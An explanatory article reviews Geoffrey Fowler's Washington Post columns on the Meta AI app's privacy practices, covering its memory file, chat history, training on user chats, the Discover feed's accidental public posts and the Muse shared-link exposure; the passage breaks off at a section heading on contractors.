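# Geoffrey A. Fowler on the privacy risks of the Meta AI app

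## What is the Meta AI app, and how did Fowler come to test it?

The Meta AI app is a phone app for talking to Meta AI, the chatbot from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta released the app on 29 April 2025. Before then, people used the chatbot through Meta's other apps or on the web. A week after the release, Geoffrey A. Fowler, then the technology columnist at The Washington Post, published a column on his own tests of the app (the "May column"). He judged it more intrusive on privacy than competing chatbots. He covered Meta AI again in mid-December 2025 in a guide to the privacy settings of five chatbots (the "December column").

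### The app at launch

Meta (2025) presented the app as "a first step toward building a more personal AI". It ran on Llama 4, then the company's newest large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce replies. Users could type or speak to the app and have it make and edit images. In the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, they could also switch on a demonstration of a newer voice chat, which generated speech directly instead of reading out a written answer but had no access to the web.

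The app also replaced Meta View, the companion app for the Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses. Meta told owners that their photos, videos and device settings would move across automatically. They could start a conversation on the glasses and find it later in the history tab on their phone. So some of the app's first users probably came to it to manage their glasses, not because they particularly wanted a new chatbot.

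The app's main selling point was personalization. Meta AI could tailor its answers using a person's profile on Meta's products and the content they had liked or engaged with, a feature Meta first offered in the United States and Canada. If someone had linked their Facebook and Instagram accounts through Meta's Accounts Center, the chatbot could draw on both. The app also introduced the Discover feed, a public stream where people could post their exchanges with the chatbot and copy or adapt other people's prompts.

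Axios' *New Meta app aims to make AI a social experience*, published on launch day, said Meta's extensive knowledge of its users would set its assistant apart from those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Meta's chief product officer, Chris Cox, made a similar point to The Verge, saying that the app "remembers everything I've told it" and that he expected personalization to be "a big differentiator".

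In its launch post, Meta wrote that "Meta AI is built to get to know you", but it also assured users that they were "in control" and that only what they chose to post would reach the feed. It described the Facebook and Instagram data as information that people had "already chosen to share". These promises are narrower than they sound. Under the heading "You're In Control of Your Experience", Meta explained only how to start a voice conversation at the touch of a button and how to have voice on by default. It did not mention advertising, or that it would train future AI models on people's chats. Axios raised advertising the same day, noting that Meta's business model left open how the chatbot would interact with ads over time.

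### History, memory and training

A language model does not by itself retain anything from one conversation to the next. A chatbot can bring up something a user mentioned last month because the company stored a record and fed part of it back to the model. A single chat can end up in three different places, and much of the argument over Meta AI depends on distinguishing between them.

Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025) describes a memory feature that the company began to introduce on WhatsApp and Messenger at the end of 2024, some months before the Meta AI app existed. In one example, someone asks Meta AI for breakfast ideas. It suggests an omelette, and she replies that she is vegan.

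The **chat history** is the transcript of that exchange, omelette included. It lets her reopen the conversation and carry on with it.

The **memory** is a much shorter list of facts that the software has extracted from her chats, here that she is a vegan. The software gives these facts to the model along with her later questions, so if she asks for a recipe weeks later, it should contain no eggs. Fowler calls Meta's version of this list the Memory file. Users can add to it by telling the chatbot to remember something, but the system also picks out details unprompted. Sampson and Bogen (2025), in *How Advanced AI Systems Are Personalized*, similarly distinguish the details people volunteer to get tailored answers from the preferences a provider infers from their behavior over time. Inference is the greater privacy problem because the user may not know it has happened. According to Meta, details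 from chats also carry over between accounts in the same Accounts Center.

The **training set** is the text and other data a company uses to build or improve later versions of its model. If the breakfast chat goes into it, the chat becomes one of an enormous number of examples, and any effect it has is on a model that everybody uses. Training adjusts the numerical values inside the model and doesn't create an entry for the vegan user that an engineer could later find and delete. Meta states on its help pages that it uses people's interactions with its AIs "to improve AI at Meta".

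Because the three are separate, clearing one can leave the others as they were. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, warns that turning off memory does not delete past chats, and that ChatGPT may form new memories from any remaining chats if memory is turned back on. Deleting a transcript does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Some chatbots offer a temporary chat, which Fowler, in *Your AI chatbot keeps a file on you* (the December column), likens to a web browser's private mode. Their makers do not save these conversations to the history, add them to the memory or use them for training.

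What Meta AI takes from Facebook and Instagram falls outside this scheme altogether. Meta has that information before the user has typed a word.

### Fowler and his two columns

Fowler trained as an anthropologist and spent 16 years at The Wall Street Journal, the last four on its "Personal Technology" column. Roush (2026) reports in *Washington Post tech columnist Fowler among the layoffs* that Fowler began his column at the Post in October 2017. Harvard Magazine's *Technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler* (2019) describes him as having little interest in which company or billionaire is ahead. He compares his job to that of a "relationship counselor" between people and their devices, and he keeps asking, "So, is this really working for us?"

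He tests products by using them himself and seeing what happens to his own data. To check an Apple advertisement about privacy, he had a friend who once worked at the National Security Agency hack his iPhone and watch where it sent information. In one week, the phone sent data to 5,400 trackers, mostly through apps. For another column, he went through thousands of recordings that his Amazon Echo speaker had kept over four years. He also checks whether companies keep their promises. Online Journalism Awards' *We The Users* (2023) cites a follow-up, almost a year after his first column on the subject, in which he found that Google was not consistently deleting sensitive data as it had said it would.

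The title of that awards entry is Fowler's motto, which he credits to a colleague, Chris Velazco, in *The truth about covering tech at Bezos's Washington Post*. He is openly an advocate, and describes his purpose there as being "on the side of the users of technology". He also told Harvard Magazine that some people in the Bay Area probably find him too negative about technology. He is likely to look harder for what an app does against its users than for what it does well, but that is no reason to doubt what he found on the screen.

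In the May column, Fowler applied this method to the Meta AI app, which was then about a week old. He wanted to learn what it would gather about him and how much of that he could prevent or undo. He deliberately talked to the chatbot about sensitive subjects, then checked the app's settings to see what it had stored, and compared its controls with those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Academics writing for the University of Sydney (2025) were already citing the column on 8 May.

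The December column was more practical. "Give me 15 minutes", Fowler told his readers, and he would help them protect themselves. He went through the controls of ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, picked out the worst default settings and explained how to change each one. He chose the settings in consultation with Jennifer King of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America. The guide came out the week Meta began using people's conversations with its chatbot to target advertising. beSpacific's *ChatGPT’s year-end review knows way too much* excerpts a later version, which opened with ChatGPT's annual summary of each user's chats.

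On 4 February 2026 the Post laid off Fowler, along with most of its technology reporters and more than 300 other journalists, and he moved his writing to the newsletter platform Substack. He still posts there, but in May 2026 he also became Head of Public Engagement at the Youth AI Safety Institute, a testing organization that the children's nonprofit Common Sense Media (2026) had just launched. Its funders include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, both with ties to Meta's competitors, though Fowler says that they have no say over what the Institute publishes. He wrote both columns before he took the job, so the funding has no bearing on them, but it is relevant to anything he writes about Meta AI from now on.

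### The verdict and Meta's reply

Fowler judged in May that Meta AI "pushes the limits on privacy" much further than ChatGPT or Gemini. He based this on the app's link to Facebook and Instagram, how much it kept by default, and Meta's use of chats for training. He also quoted Winters, who called the disclosures and privacy choices "laughably bad".

Thomas Richards, a spokesman for Meta, replied that the company had provided "valuable personalization" on its platforms for decades and that the Meta AI app "is no different". He added, "We provide transparency and control throughout, so people can manage their experience". In the reply Fowler printed, Richards did not dispute any particular finding. Fowler was comparing the app with other chatbots, while Richards compared it with Facebook and Instagram. They could both be right, since the app may treat personal data just as Meta's social networks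 do and still collect far more than ChatGPT. Anyone can check whether the controls give users real control by opening the settings.

The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *Digital Skeletons in the AI Closet*, accepted Fowler's concern but objected to his framing. The May column opens with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, finding "a new way to invade your privacy", and Siegler thought this made a business strategy look like one man's creepiness. He argued that Meta was personalizing its chatbot because it believed this would help it win the competition in AI. His argument is stronger here, because in the Cox interview a senior executive advertises what alarmed Fowler. Meta and Fowler largely agreed that the app would remember a great deal about its users, but disagreed about whether users should welcome this.

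Fowler's column, which favors ChatGPT over Meta AI, discloses that the Post had a content partnership with OpenAI. A reader may reasonably wonder about a verdict that favors the newspaper's business partner, though Gemini also came out ahead of Meta AI, and the column discloses no such partnership with Google. The December column repeats the OpenAI disclosure, but it also criticizes ChatGPT and says that "All of the bots have privacy issues".

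The May column is one reporter's hands-on test of one version of an app, with comment from experts at consumer and digital rights organizations. Such a test is good evidence of what an app displays and which controls it lacks, because anyone with the same version can repeat the steps. It is much weaker evidence of how often the same results occur, since Fowler used his own account, with years of Facebook and Instagram data behind it, and other people's results may have differed. He also couldn't observe what Meta did with the data on its servers, so he had to rely on the company's terms and statements. He has been frank about these limits, describing his former self in *What is AI doing to our kids?* as "one columnist with a Best Buy receipt and 1,400 words". But there was little other evidence. King, whose team at Stanford compared the privacy policies of six AI companies, including Meta,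 told Stanford HAI that almost no research had examined the privacy practices of these tools.

Bloomberg's *Meta’s Consumer AI App Has Persistent Flaws Months After Debut* (August 2025) made a different complaint, calling the app "under-personalized" and inconsistent. This is compatible with Fowler's account of a chatbot that could describe him in emojis the first time he opened it. A company can hold a great deal of information about someone, which creates the privacy risk, and still use it poorly in its answers.

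The app has also changed a good deal since Fowler first opened it. By August 2026, according to Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (2026), Meta had added a desktop version for Mac and let users connect Meta AI to their Google Workspace accounts, which gives it access to business e-mail, calendars and documents. Fowler had expected his instructions to go out of date. He warned in December that technology companies like to move their settings around, and he asked readers to e-mail him when they found one out of place.

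## What does the app remember about a user, and can the user stop it?

### What the chatbot takes from Facebook and Instagram

When Fowler first opened the Meta AI app, he asked it to "describe me in three emojis". He wrote that it could do this by drawing on years of personal information that Facebook and Instagram had tracked. On its own, the test is weak evidence that the answer came from his social media accounts, because a chatbot will produce three emojis even without any information about the user. Fowler also did not print the emojis, so readers cannot judge how well they fit him.

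An example of the feature that Meta published in January 2025 is better evidence. A user asks for something fun to do with the family at the weekend, and the chatbot suggests tickets for a country music show at the local arena and a table at a brunch spot. It draws on the home location in the user's Facebook profile, videos of country singers the user recently watched on Meta's apps, and earlier chats in which the user mentioned having a partner and two young children. The user never mentioned liking country music, but Meta inferred it from the videos. According to its help pages, Meta also personalizes answers using a person's age, gender and location, and interests it infers from the content and ads they view.

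Someone who sets up the app with an existing Facebook or Instagram account gives the chatbot access to what that network has collected, including, as Fowler pointed out, any ideas about the person that are "way off-base". To keep the data separate, they have to create a separate Meta AI account. Users make this choice during setup, before they have seen what the chatbot does with the information.

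### The Memory file

Fowler then chatted with Meta AI about several subjects he chose because they were sensitive. In the settings afterwards, he found a Memory file that listed his interests as natural fertility techniques, divorce, child custody, a payday loan (a small, short-term, high-interest loan) and tax evasion laws.

Meta told Fowler that it tries not to add sensitive topics to the file. In its help pages, as of March 2026, Meta says that users may have to ask explicitly before the chatbot saves details about "certain topics", which it does not name there. Meta also says that the chatbot cannot save inappropriate or unsafe details. Whatever filter Meta used in May 2025 let through entries about Fowler's health, family and money. He does not mention any sensitive subject that the filter kept out, so his test does not show how often it failed.

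The entries were misleading as well as sensitive. The app recorded each subject as an "interest" without noting why it had come up. Fowler was running a test, and someone with a real question about tax evasion laws might be an accountant, a student or a crime novelist.

Miranda Bogen, a director at the Center for Democracy & Technology who co-wrote *How Advanced AI Systems Are Personalized*, had a similar experience. She told Fowler that after she mentioned baby bottles to Meta AI, the chatbot took her for a parent. People mention baby bottles for other reasons, such as buying a present. Bogen worried that a chatbot could start "steering people in directions that maybe aren't what they intend" based on such guesses, and that personalization could bring new kinds of bias to systems already prone to stereotypes. Wrongly assuming that someone has a baby might only produce some useless shopping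 suggestions, but a mistake about money trouble or a divorce could affect advice on much more serious matters, and the user may have no idea why the advice has changed.

Like Meta AI, ChatGPT has made this kind of mistake. Fowler reported in December that its memory listed him as the owner of a spin studio.

A second set of tests raised more serious doubts about Meta's filter. On 28 August 2025 Common Sense Media (2025), whose new institute Fowler joined the following year, recommended that nobody under 18 use Meta AI, and The Washington Post reported on the study the same day. Its testers had posed as teenagers. The full assessment, *Meta AI*, reproduces what the chatbot remembered from one wide-ranging conversation. The list kept unsafe material about the supposed teenager's health but left out that she loved her sister and liked history class. Common Sense Media described the memory as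 "fixated" on the most dangerous details, which overstates it somewhat, since the list also contains harmless entries, such as wanting to buy new clothes. But a filter for unsafe details ought to catch the dangerous entries. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1200*, the evidence comes from structured testing and not from confirmed harm to an identified person.

### Does the stored information change the answers?

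Fowler wrote that everything Facebook and Instagram had collected "will shape the responses" of the chatbot. Bloomberg's complaint in August 2025 that the app was "under-personalized" suggests that this often did not happen. Gizmodo's *Nobody Likes Zuckerberg’s Glitchy AI App* described conversations as "siloed across apps" and reported that the chatbot did not retain context from earlier chats unless someone had explicitly set it up to. In the reply to Bloomberg that Gizmodo quotes, Meta's spokesperson did not contest the criticism and called the app "just the first of many steps".

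Gizmodo's description is hard to reconcile with the Memory file, which Fowler found already filled in, unless Gizmodo was describing what users noticed in the answers. Fowler's evidence of what the app stored is more direct, because he opened the settings and read it. He gives much less evidence of how far the stored information influenced later answers, only the emojis and Bogen's account of the baby bottles. The strongest evidence of influence comes from Common Sense Media, whose testers found that the chatbot brought up the harmful details again in later chats. Personalization in 2025 seems to have been erratic, since the app sometimes failed to use what it had stored and at other times used details it should never have kept. The phrase "will shape" was therefore too strong, and "can shape" would have been accurate.

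### Deleting a question about a payday loan

By default, the Meta AI app kept a transcript or voice recording of every conversation. Fowler found no switch to stop it from saving chats or memories, and no temporary chat mode. The closest he could get was using the Meta AI website without logging in. Otherwise, users could only delete what the app had saved, which took more than one step when Fowler tried it.

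Suppose a logged-in user types a question about payday loans. The app saves the transcript in the chat history, extracts from it a short note that the user is interested in a payday loan, and adds the note to the Memory file. The user can find these two records in different parts of the app, and Meta may also use the chat for training. If the user speaks the question instead, there is also a recording. Under its autumn 2026 rules, Meta keeps the recording in the history "temporarily", without specifying how long, while the text transcript stays.

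When Fowler deleted his memories, the app warned him that they were not totally gone. Deleting an entry from the Memory file removed the app's summary, but the original chat remained in his history, and Meta AI could still use it. Meta confirms on its help page about deleting remembered details that the chatbot may still refer to a deleted detail "if you've recently chatted about it".

So Fowler found the original chat in his history and deleted that too. Both copies he could see were now gone, and the chatbot should have had nothing left from that conversation to draw on, though he does not report asking it about loans again to check. Neither deletion affected the data in his Facebook and Instagram accounts or undid any training Meta had already done on the chat.

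Fowler also found what he called "the nuclear option", a setting that told the app to delete everything. In autumn 2026, Meta described a version of this setting called "Delete all chats and media". Meta says users will then no longer see their chats in the history or their images in the media section. The instructions do not mention the Memory file, which has its own page in the settings, so anyone who uses the bulk deletion may want to check that page too.

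Ben Winters had this kind of thing in mind when he called the disclosures and privacy choices "laughably bad". He told Fowler that he would use the app only for "surface-level, fun prompts" and subjects unrelated to his personal information, desires or fears. He was a little harsh about the disclosures, since the warning about the leftover chat was accurate and appeared when Fowler needed it. But Fowler saw it only because he looked for a way to delete something. A user who asks about payday loans and closes the app would never see it. Meta's help pages of March 2026 describe an earlier signal, a "Memory updated" label that appears under a message when the chatbot saves a detail and opens the list when tapped. Users can at least learn from it that the file exists. Winters's criticism of the choices holds up well, because a label that appears after the software has saved something does not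 let anyone refuse.

### How the other chatbots compared

The December column helps show which complaints were specific to Meta. The table lists the controls Fowler found at that time.

| Chatbot | Clearing the chat history | Switch to turn memory off | Temporary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | By hand | Yes | Yes |
| Claude | By hand | Yes, for paid accounts | Yes |
| Gemini | Automatic after a set time, or keep no history | Yes | Yes |
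| Meta AI | By hand | No, only deletion of individual memories | No |
| Copilot (personal version) | By hand | Yes | No |

Saving every chat by default was normal. Gemini kept conversations for 18 months unless the user changed the setting, and it was the only one of the five chatbots that Fowler credited with automatic deletion. Neither Copilot nor Meta AI had a temporary chat, and he suggested logging out of both before asking anything private. Only Meta AI lacked a way to turn off memory. "You can't stop Meta AI from building memories of you", he wrote, seven months after he first reported the problem.

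Deleting information from ChatGPT can also take more than one step. Fox News' *Mark Zuckerberg's vision for Meta to 'own' AI space raises questions*, from August 2026, cites a similar warning from OpenAI that fully removing a piece of information can mean deleting related chats and files as well as the memory. But a ChatGPT user, unlike a Meta AI user, could have turned memory off beforehand or asked about the payday loan in a temporary chat, leaving no memory to delete. The controls at Meta's competitors have not changed much since. Which?, the British consumer organization, describes broadly similar ones in its guide to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude.

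### Incognito Chat

Meta has since announced its own temporary chat, Incognito Chat, for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app in *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (13 May 2026). Meta does not save these conversations, and the messages disappear by default.

On paper, Incognito Chat is more private than the temporary chats Fowler recommended in other chatbots. Those chats normally don't appear in the user's history, but the company keeps them on its servers for a while. MacRumors (2026) reports that Google keeps them for up to three days and OpenAI for 30, and Anthropic also keeps Claude's incognito chats for 30 days by default. Meta says that it cannot read Incognito Chats even while the chatbot is answering. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) explains the method. The phone encrypts the question and sends it to a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of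 a server meant to keep out even the company running it. Another company's relay helps to hide the user's internet address. When the user closes the app or locks the phone, the session ends and the system discards its context. If all this works as Meta describes, someone who asks about a payday loan in an Incognito Chat has no transcript to find and delete later.

Outsiders have had trouble confirming that it does. Meta says anyone can check the system against public logs hosted by the internet company Cloudflare. In May 2026 the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of those logs and reported that 30 were still at their starting point and 10 had not been set up. TechRepublic points out that this casts doubt on the means of checking but does not show that Meta could read anyone's chats. Meta also did not say in its announcement whether the chatbot still uses a person's existing memories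 or Facebook profile in an Incognito Chat, whereas Anthropic says Claude's incognito chats do not use existing memory.

It is also unclear how many people have the feature. Meta said in May that it would roll out "over the coming months", and in mid-August TechRepublic found the same wording on the page and cautioned that availability might vary. In *Meta's new motto*, an Axios article of 25 September, Fried (2026) reported that incognito chats and private processing had spread from WhatsApp to other Meta apps. She added that some of the privacy options in Muse, the AI agent Meta launched that month, were not available to people using the chatbot through Facebook, Instagram or the Meta AI app. Fowler's statement that Meta AI has no temporary chat is therefore out of date, although some users of the app may still not have one.

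In March 2026, Meta's help page listed two ways to delete remembered details, in the settings or by telling the chatbot to forget something, but no way to stop it from saving new ones. Incognito Chat only partly makes up for this, because users have to recognize that a subject is sensitive before they raise it, and few would think to open a private session to mention baby bottles.

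## How did users' personal chats end up in a public feed?

Fowler reported very little about the Discover feed. In his May column, Fowler (2025) described it in one sentence as "a new social network for people to share their AI conversations and images" and raised no concern about it. By December, he was warning that some people had "inadvertently" shared chats, pictures and videos with the public, and he told readers how to remove them. Other journalists did the detailed reporting in June 2025. One of their articles, *Meta AI users confide on sex, God and Trump* (2025), appeared in Fowler's newspaper, The Washington Post, but was separate from his columns.

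### From a private chat to a public post

Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesman, told The Washington Post that chats were private by default and reached the public Discover feed only if the user tapped the buttons to share or publish them. The share button was in the top right corner of the screen. Tapping it opened a preview, where the user had to tap "Post" to publish the chat.

Some coverage misreported how chats reached the feed. CPO Magazine's *Meta AI Adds Warning That All Prompts, Including Those With Personal Information* said the feed could pull prompts from any earlier conversation. One version of the Mozilla Foundation's petition *Meta* accused the company of "quietly turning private AI chats into public content" and demanded that it make chats private by default, which they already were. The foundation, a nonprofit that owns the maker of the Firefox browser, had a stronger case when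 it complained about the design of the sharing screens.

Personal chats ended up in the public feed because people misunderstood what "Share" meant in the Meta AI app. On most phones, "Share" opens a menu of contacts and apps, and nothing is sent until the user picks a recipient. In ChatGPT and Gemini, sharing a chat meant choosing to create a link to it. In the Meta AI app, "Share" led to a public feed, and according to The Washington Post, the button did not explicitly tell users where their conversation would appear or what other people would be able to see. Android Authority's *Meta AI's public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025) reported that some users seemed to think they were saving the chat privately, though it also mentioned a small disclaimer that gave attentive users some warning.

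Engadget's *Meta warns users to 'avoid sharing personal or sensitive information'* quotes Rachel Tobac, a security expert who had previously partnered with Meta, as saying that people "do not expect their AI chat bot prompts to show up" in a social feed. She attributed the confusion to what they had learned from other chatbots. Meta had reason to anticipate it. Its vice president of product, Connor Hayes, told The Verge that the company added the social features to show people new to AI what they could use a chatbot for, and newcomers are the people least likely to know what an unfamiliar button does. According to The Washington Post, Zuckerberg said in an April 2025 podcast interview that a leading use of Meta AI was preparing for hard conversations with people the user knew. Meta therefore knew that users were bringing intimate matters to the chatbot when it put a public feed in the same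 app.

A post could also reveal who had written it. Users could choose a different username for Discover, but The Washington Post found that some posts showed real identities. Many people had signed in with an Instagram or Facebook account, and 404 Media's *Meta Invents New Way to Humiliate Users With Feed of People's Chats* reports that it was easy to connect chats to real people through that login. The feed could also include recordings of voice chats, which gave another clue to the speaker's identity.

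### What observers found

The feed attracted wide attention in the second week of June. Justine Moore, a technology investor, wrote on X on 11 June that it came almost entirely from older people who seemed to have no idea that their conversations were public. The next day, in a list reproduced by Gizmodo, she reported that in an hour of browsing she had seen medical and tax records, private details of court cases, draft apology letters for crimes, home addresses and confessions of affairs. She declined to post any of them.

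Reporters who checked the app quickly found similar material. Android Authority found some within minutes of signing up. Engadget found a question about bowel trouble and another about whether a relative could be liable for an employer's unpaid taxes. The Washington Post described a man who wanted to help a friend come out as gay, along with many questions about marriages and breakups.

Some recordings revealed personal details beyond the speaker's question. Fast Company Middle East described one in which a woman asked about folic acid and also disclosed her age and that she was past menopause. Futurism found a rambling recording of more than an hour that touched on politics and included a request for directions from the user's current location. It seems unlikely that anyone would choose to publish that recording as an example of what AI can do.

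All of these observers scrolled through whatever the app showed them and noted what struck them. Their accounts establish that the sensitive posts existed, and several people found them independently within minutes, which suggests that they were not especially rare. The accounts don't show what share of all posts were sensitive. Most of what The Washington Post listed was much less alarming, such as questions about picky toddlers, budgeting and the divinity of Jesus, and the feed was also full of AI-generated images. The newspaper also reported that once the feature became well known, some users appeared to be promoting comical conversations on purpose, so a few of the most embarrassing exchanges may have been jokes.

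### Were the posts accidental?

Soon after the launch, Victoria Song wrote in The Verge article *Meta's AI app is a nightmarish social feed* that people had probably shared "very little" of the feed by accident. When she tried the sharing process herself, tapping Share opened a large window with a notice that she was about to post everything publicly, and she then had to click a separate Post button.

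Her conclusion deserves weight because she based it on the actual steps, which many later articles barely described. But she was testing the Meta AI website, where she saw a large window. Android Authority's report on the app mentioned a small disclaimer, so people on their phones may have had a weaker warning. She also saw a different mix of posts, the vast majority of them experiments with image generation, which people have little reason to hide. A few still made her feel that she was eavesdropping, though, including one that read like a therapy session about buying Bitcoin.

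Meta defended the feed on similar grounds. A spokesperson told Engadget that the company had designed posting to take several steps in order to create some friction. This means that Meta did not publish chats without any action by users, and that a single accidental tap is an unlikely explanation. But two deliberate taps don't show that someone meant to post publicly, because a person who believes that Share means "save" would also tap through both screens. Meta did not respond when Gizmodo asked why so many users might have posted private queries by mistake.

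The best evidence of mistakes comes from users who tried to take something back. According to Engadget, one man added "keep this private" to posts that were already public, so he clearly misunderstood something about them. The Washington Post saw a person, apparently under their real name, ask the chatbot to delete an exchange after an embarrassing question. Android Authority described someone whose request to remove a phone number failed and also appeared in the feed. These last two cases are a little more ambiguous, since the users may have regretted telling the chatbot something before they knew that anyone else could read it. Either way, they seem to have thought that asking the chatbot would undo the problem.

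For most of the other posts, observers inferred from the content that users had shared them by mistake. That inference is often reasonable, since few people would knowingly publish their tax records or home address. It is weaker for questions about dating or relationships, which some people discuss openly online. Gizmodo's writer admitted he was guessing about the posts of this kind that he described.

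One user asked Meta AI why so many people were accidentally posting "super personal stuff". The chatbot replied that the platform's defaults might make it easy to overshare. It was wrong about the defaults, and a chatbot's speculation is not evidence about the app it runs in.

No count of accidental posts appears to exist. The Mozilla Foundation asked Meta to disclose how many users had unknowingly shared private information, but Meta, which was in the best position to find out, has published no figure. Song's "very little" and Moore's "almost entirely" are impressions. Fowler wrote in December that "some people" had shared chats inadvertently, and the evidence supports little more than that.

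### The warning, the petition and the end of the feed

By 17 June Meta had added a clearer warning, which appeared above the "Post to feed" button when a user tapped Share. It began, "Prompts you post are public and visible to everyone". In it, Meta also advised against sharing personal or sensitive information and disclosed that it might suggest people's prompts on its other apps, so a post could appear outside Discover.

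Business Insider first spotted the change. Engadget noticed that the warning seemed to appear only the first time someone shared a chat, and the spokesperson who defended the posting process did not answer Engadget's questions about the new message. A one-time warning would still have reached newcomers when they were most likely to be confused. It would have been much less help to someone who dismissed it and posted something far more personal a month later, and no help to people who had already posted without realizing it.

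In another version of its petition, the Mozilla Foundation (2025) had meanwhile dropped its demand that Meta shut the feed down. It asked instead for clear visual signs that a post was public, better explanations at the moment of sharing, the standard phone menu for sharing, and a notice to people who had already posted, with instructions for deleting their posts permanently. By 3 July more than 10,000 people had signed. Mozilla said Meta had responded by getting in touch and "briefly" introducing a mandatory warning screen, which Mozilla wanted the company to make permanent.

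The word "briefly" may mean that Meta withdrew the screen, or that the warning did not reappear after the first share, as Engadget found. It is also unclear whether the petition led to the warning, because press coverage of the feed peaked in the same few days and Meta did not publicly explain its decision.

The feed changed at about the same time. Engadget, citing Business Insider, reported that other people's text conversations had become less common in it, and *Meta AI adds pop-up warning after users share sensitive info* (Digital Watch) described mostly AI-generated images and generic prompts, often from Meta's own accounts. That made users less likely to see a stranger's medical question while scrolling, but it did not necessarily make the old posts private. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Google had indexed chats shared to Discover and that Meta still allowed search engines to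 do so. Someone who had never installed the app could therefore find a post through a web search. By then, OpenAI had dropped a similar arrangement for shared ChatGPT conversations, conceding that it gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident.

By June 2026, Meta had dropped the Discover feed. In *Meta made its own AI-generated clickbait news feed*, Robert Hart reported for The Verge that the public stream of images and conversations had "all disappeared" and that the app now had a standard chatbot interface. He also found a "For You" page of AI-written articles. After he asked about it, Meta called the page a limited test and promised to retire it. On its help page, Meta says that posts on Meta AI and Vibes, its service for AI-generated videos, are public, but that people can post only videos made with AI. Under those rules, a user can no longer post a written conversation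 about a payday loan to a public feed, even by mistake.

### The exposure of shared Muse chats

Meta had a second problem with shared chats in October 2026, in Muse, the AI agent it had launched the month before. The weakness was in the links people used to show their work to someone else. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) had reported that Muse had more privacy options than Meta's earlier AI products, including a virtual machine designed to be private to each user.

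Muse had no public feed. A user who shared a conversation received a link to a web page, and anyone with the link could open it, generally without an account. To keep strangers out, Meta relied on a random code in each address that was too long to realistically guess. But Meta placed the code in the hostname, the part of a web address that identifies the site, next to a title describing the conversation. The address for a shared house-sale budget might have begun with "home-sale-budget" and the code.

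Before a browser opens a page, it looks up the hostname in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses. Some companies record these lookups and sell access to the archives, mainly to help security teams investigate attacks. So once a recipient opened a Muse link, the title and supposedly secret code in its hostname could end up in a searchable database. The security firm Claroc wrote that "a hostname is not a secret" in a report quoted in KIberblick's *Meta Muse* (2026). It searched one such archive for Muse's domain and found more than 6,800 hostnames from which it could reconstruct working links.

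Claroc's researchers opened only a few hundred of the shared chat pages, according to TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026). The summary of Washenko (2026), in *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*, overstates this by saying researchers accessed 6,800 shared conversations; TechSpot gives 6,800 as the number of hostnames. Most of the pages Claroc opened were unremarkable, but others included a small-business owner's loan application, a company's revenue review for its chief executive, and notes for a confidential recruitment call. KIberblick also lists a to-do list with a bank's fraud warning and part of an account number. Claroc found no evidence of misuse, though it could not tell whether anyone else had discovered the links.

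On Discover, people pressed a button without understanding that it would publish their chat. The Muse users apparently meant to show a page to a particular person, but the way Meta built the page's address exposed it to others. Claroc did not contact these users, so their intentions are unconfirmed, but people are unlikely to want strangers to read a loan application. A clearer warning on the Share button could have prevented many of the Discover posts. It would have done little for someone who sent a Muse link to a colleague, unless it had said that outsiders might find the link too. Anyone with the Meta AI app could scroll through Discover, whereas finding the Muse pages required access to a specialist archive and some idea of what to search for.

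Claroc reported the flaw to Meta on 8 October and published its findings on 18 October. Two days later, after questions from the press, Meta suspended sharing in Muse while it considered changes to "how these links can be discovered". None of 40 previously open pages loaded in a check that day. But the titles are still in the DNS archives, where Meta cannot delete them. A title that names a business and mentions a loan application may by itself reveal what its owner wanted to keep private.

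## What does Meta do with the chats, and what does Fowler advise?

Meta keeps a copy of a chat even if the user never presses Share. In May, Fowler wrote that the company kept everything he told the chatbot so that it could tailor its answers to him, train a future version of its AI and, "eventually", target him with ads. Meta was already doing the first two, and it began using chats to target ads in December 2025.

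### Training without an opt-out

Fowler reported that the contents of a user's chats, including photos and voice, would end up in Meta's training systems, and that Meta AI had no opt-out. He listed ways to opt out for four other chatbots. ChatGPT users could switch off a setting labeled "improve the model for everyone". In December, Fowler gave directions to similar switches in Claude and Copilot. Gemini users could stop training by turning off "Keep activity", but then had no chat history.

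Fowler told ChatGPT users, who had the choice, to turn training off "because you get nothing out of it" and because the quality of their answers would not suffer. Meta could therefore offer the same choice without making its chatbot any worse for the people who took it. Turning off memory is different, since a chatbot without it has less to go on.

According to Comparitech, a website that publishes privacy guides, people in the United Kingdom, the European Economic Area and Brazil can object to Meta's use of their personal data for AI training, although an objection does not stop all such use. Users in the United States still seem to have no such choice. In October 2026, the "Manage your information" menu described on Meta's help pages let users export their data, remove public videos, or delete chats and media, but included nothing about training.

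Fowler gave two reasons someone might object. The first is that many artists and writers resent companies training AI on their work without payment or credit. The second applies to anyone who types something private, because language models sometimes reproduce pieces of their training data. If a user's question about a payday loan included a name and phone number, those details could in principle appear in an answer to a stranger. Fowler attributed this concern to "some privacy advocates" and noted that many corporations let employees use only AI systems that do not train on their data.

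Meta told Fowler that it trains and tunes its models to limit the chance that private information will appear in answers to other people. Its page about training data also lists removing duplicates and "de-identifying and aggregating certain data". Removing duplicates should help, because a model is more likely to memorize text that occurs many times. But Meta promises only to limit the problem, and it gave Fowler no figure for how often private details get through. He did not report a case in which Meta AI had repeated one user's chat to another. The risk is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can say how large it is. In December, Fowler wrote that "we don't know" how well AI companies remove names, faces and addresses, or how often such details leak.

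In its terms of service, Meta warns people not to share information "that you don't want the AIs to use and retain", and Fowler advised readers to take the company at its word. Meta says on its help pages that when the chatbot cannot answer a question, the company sends the user's messages and general information, such as their region, to "select partners", which it does not name there.

### The contractors who read chats

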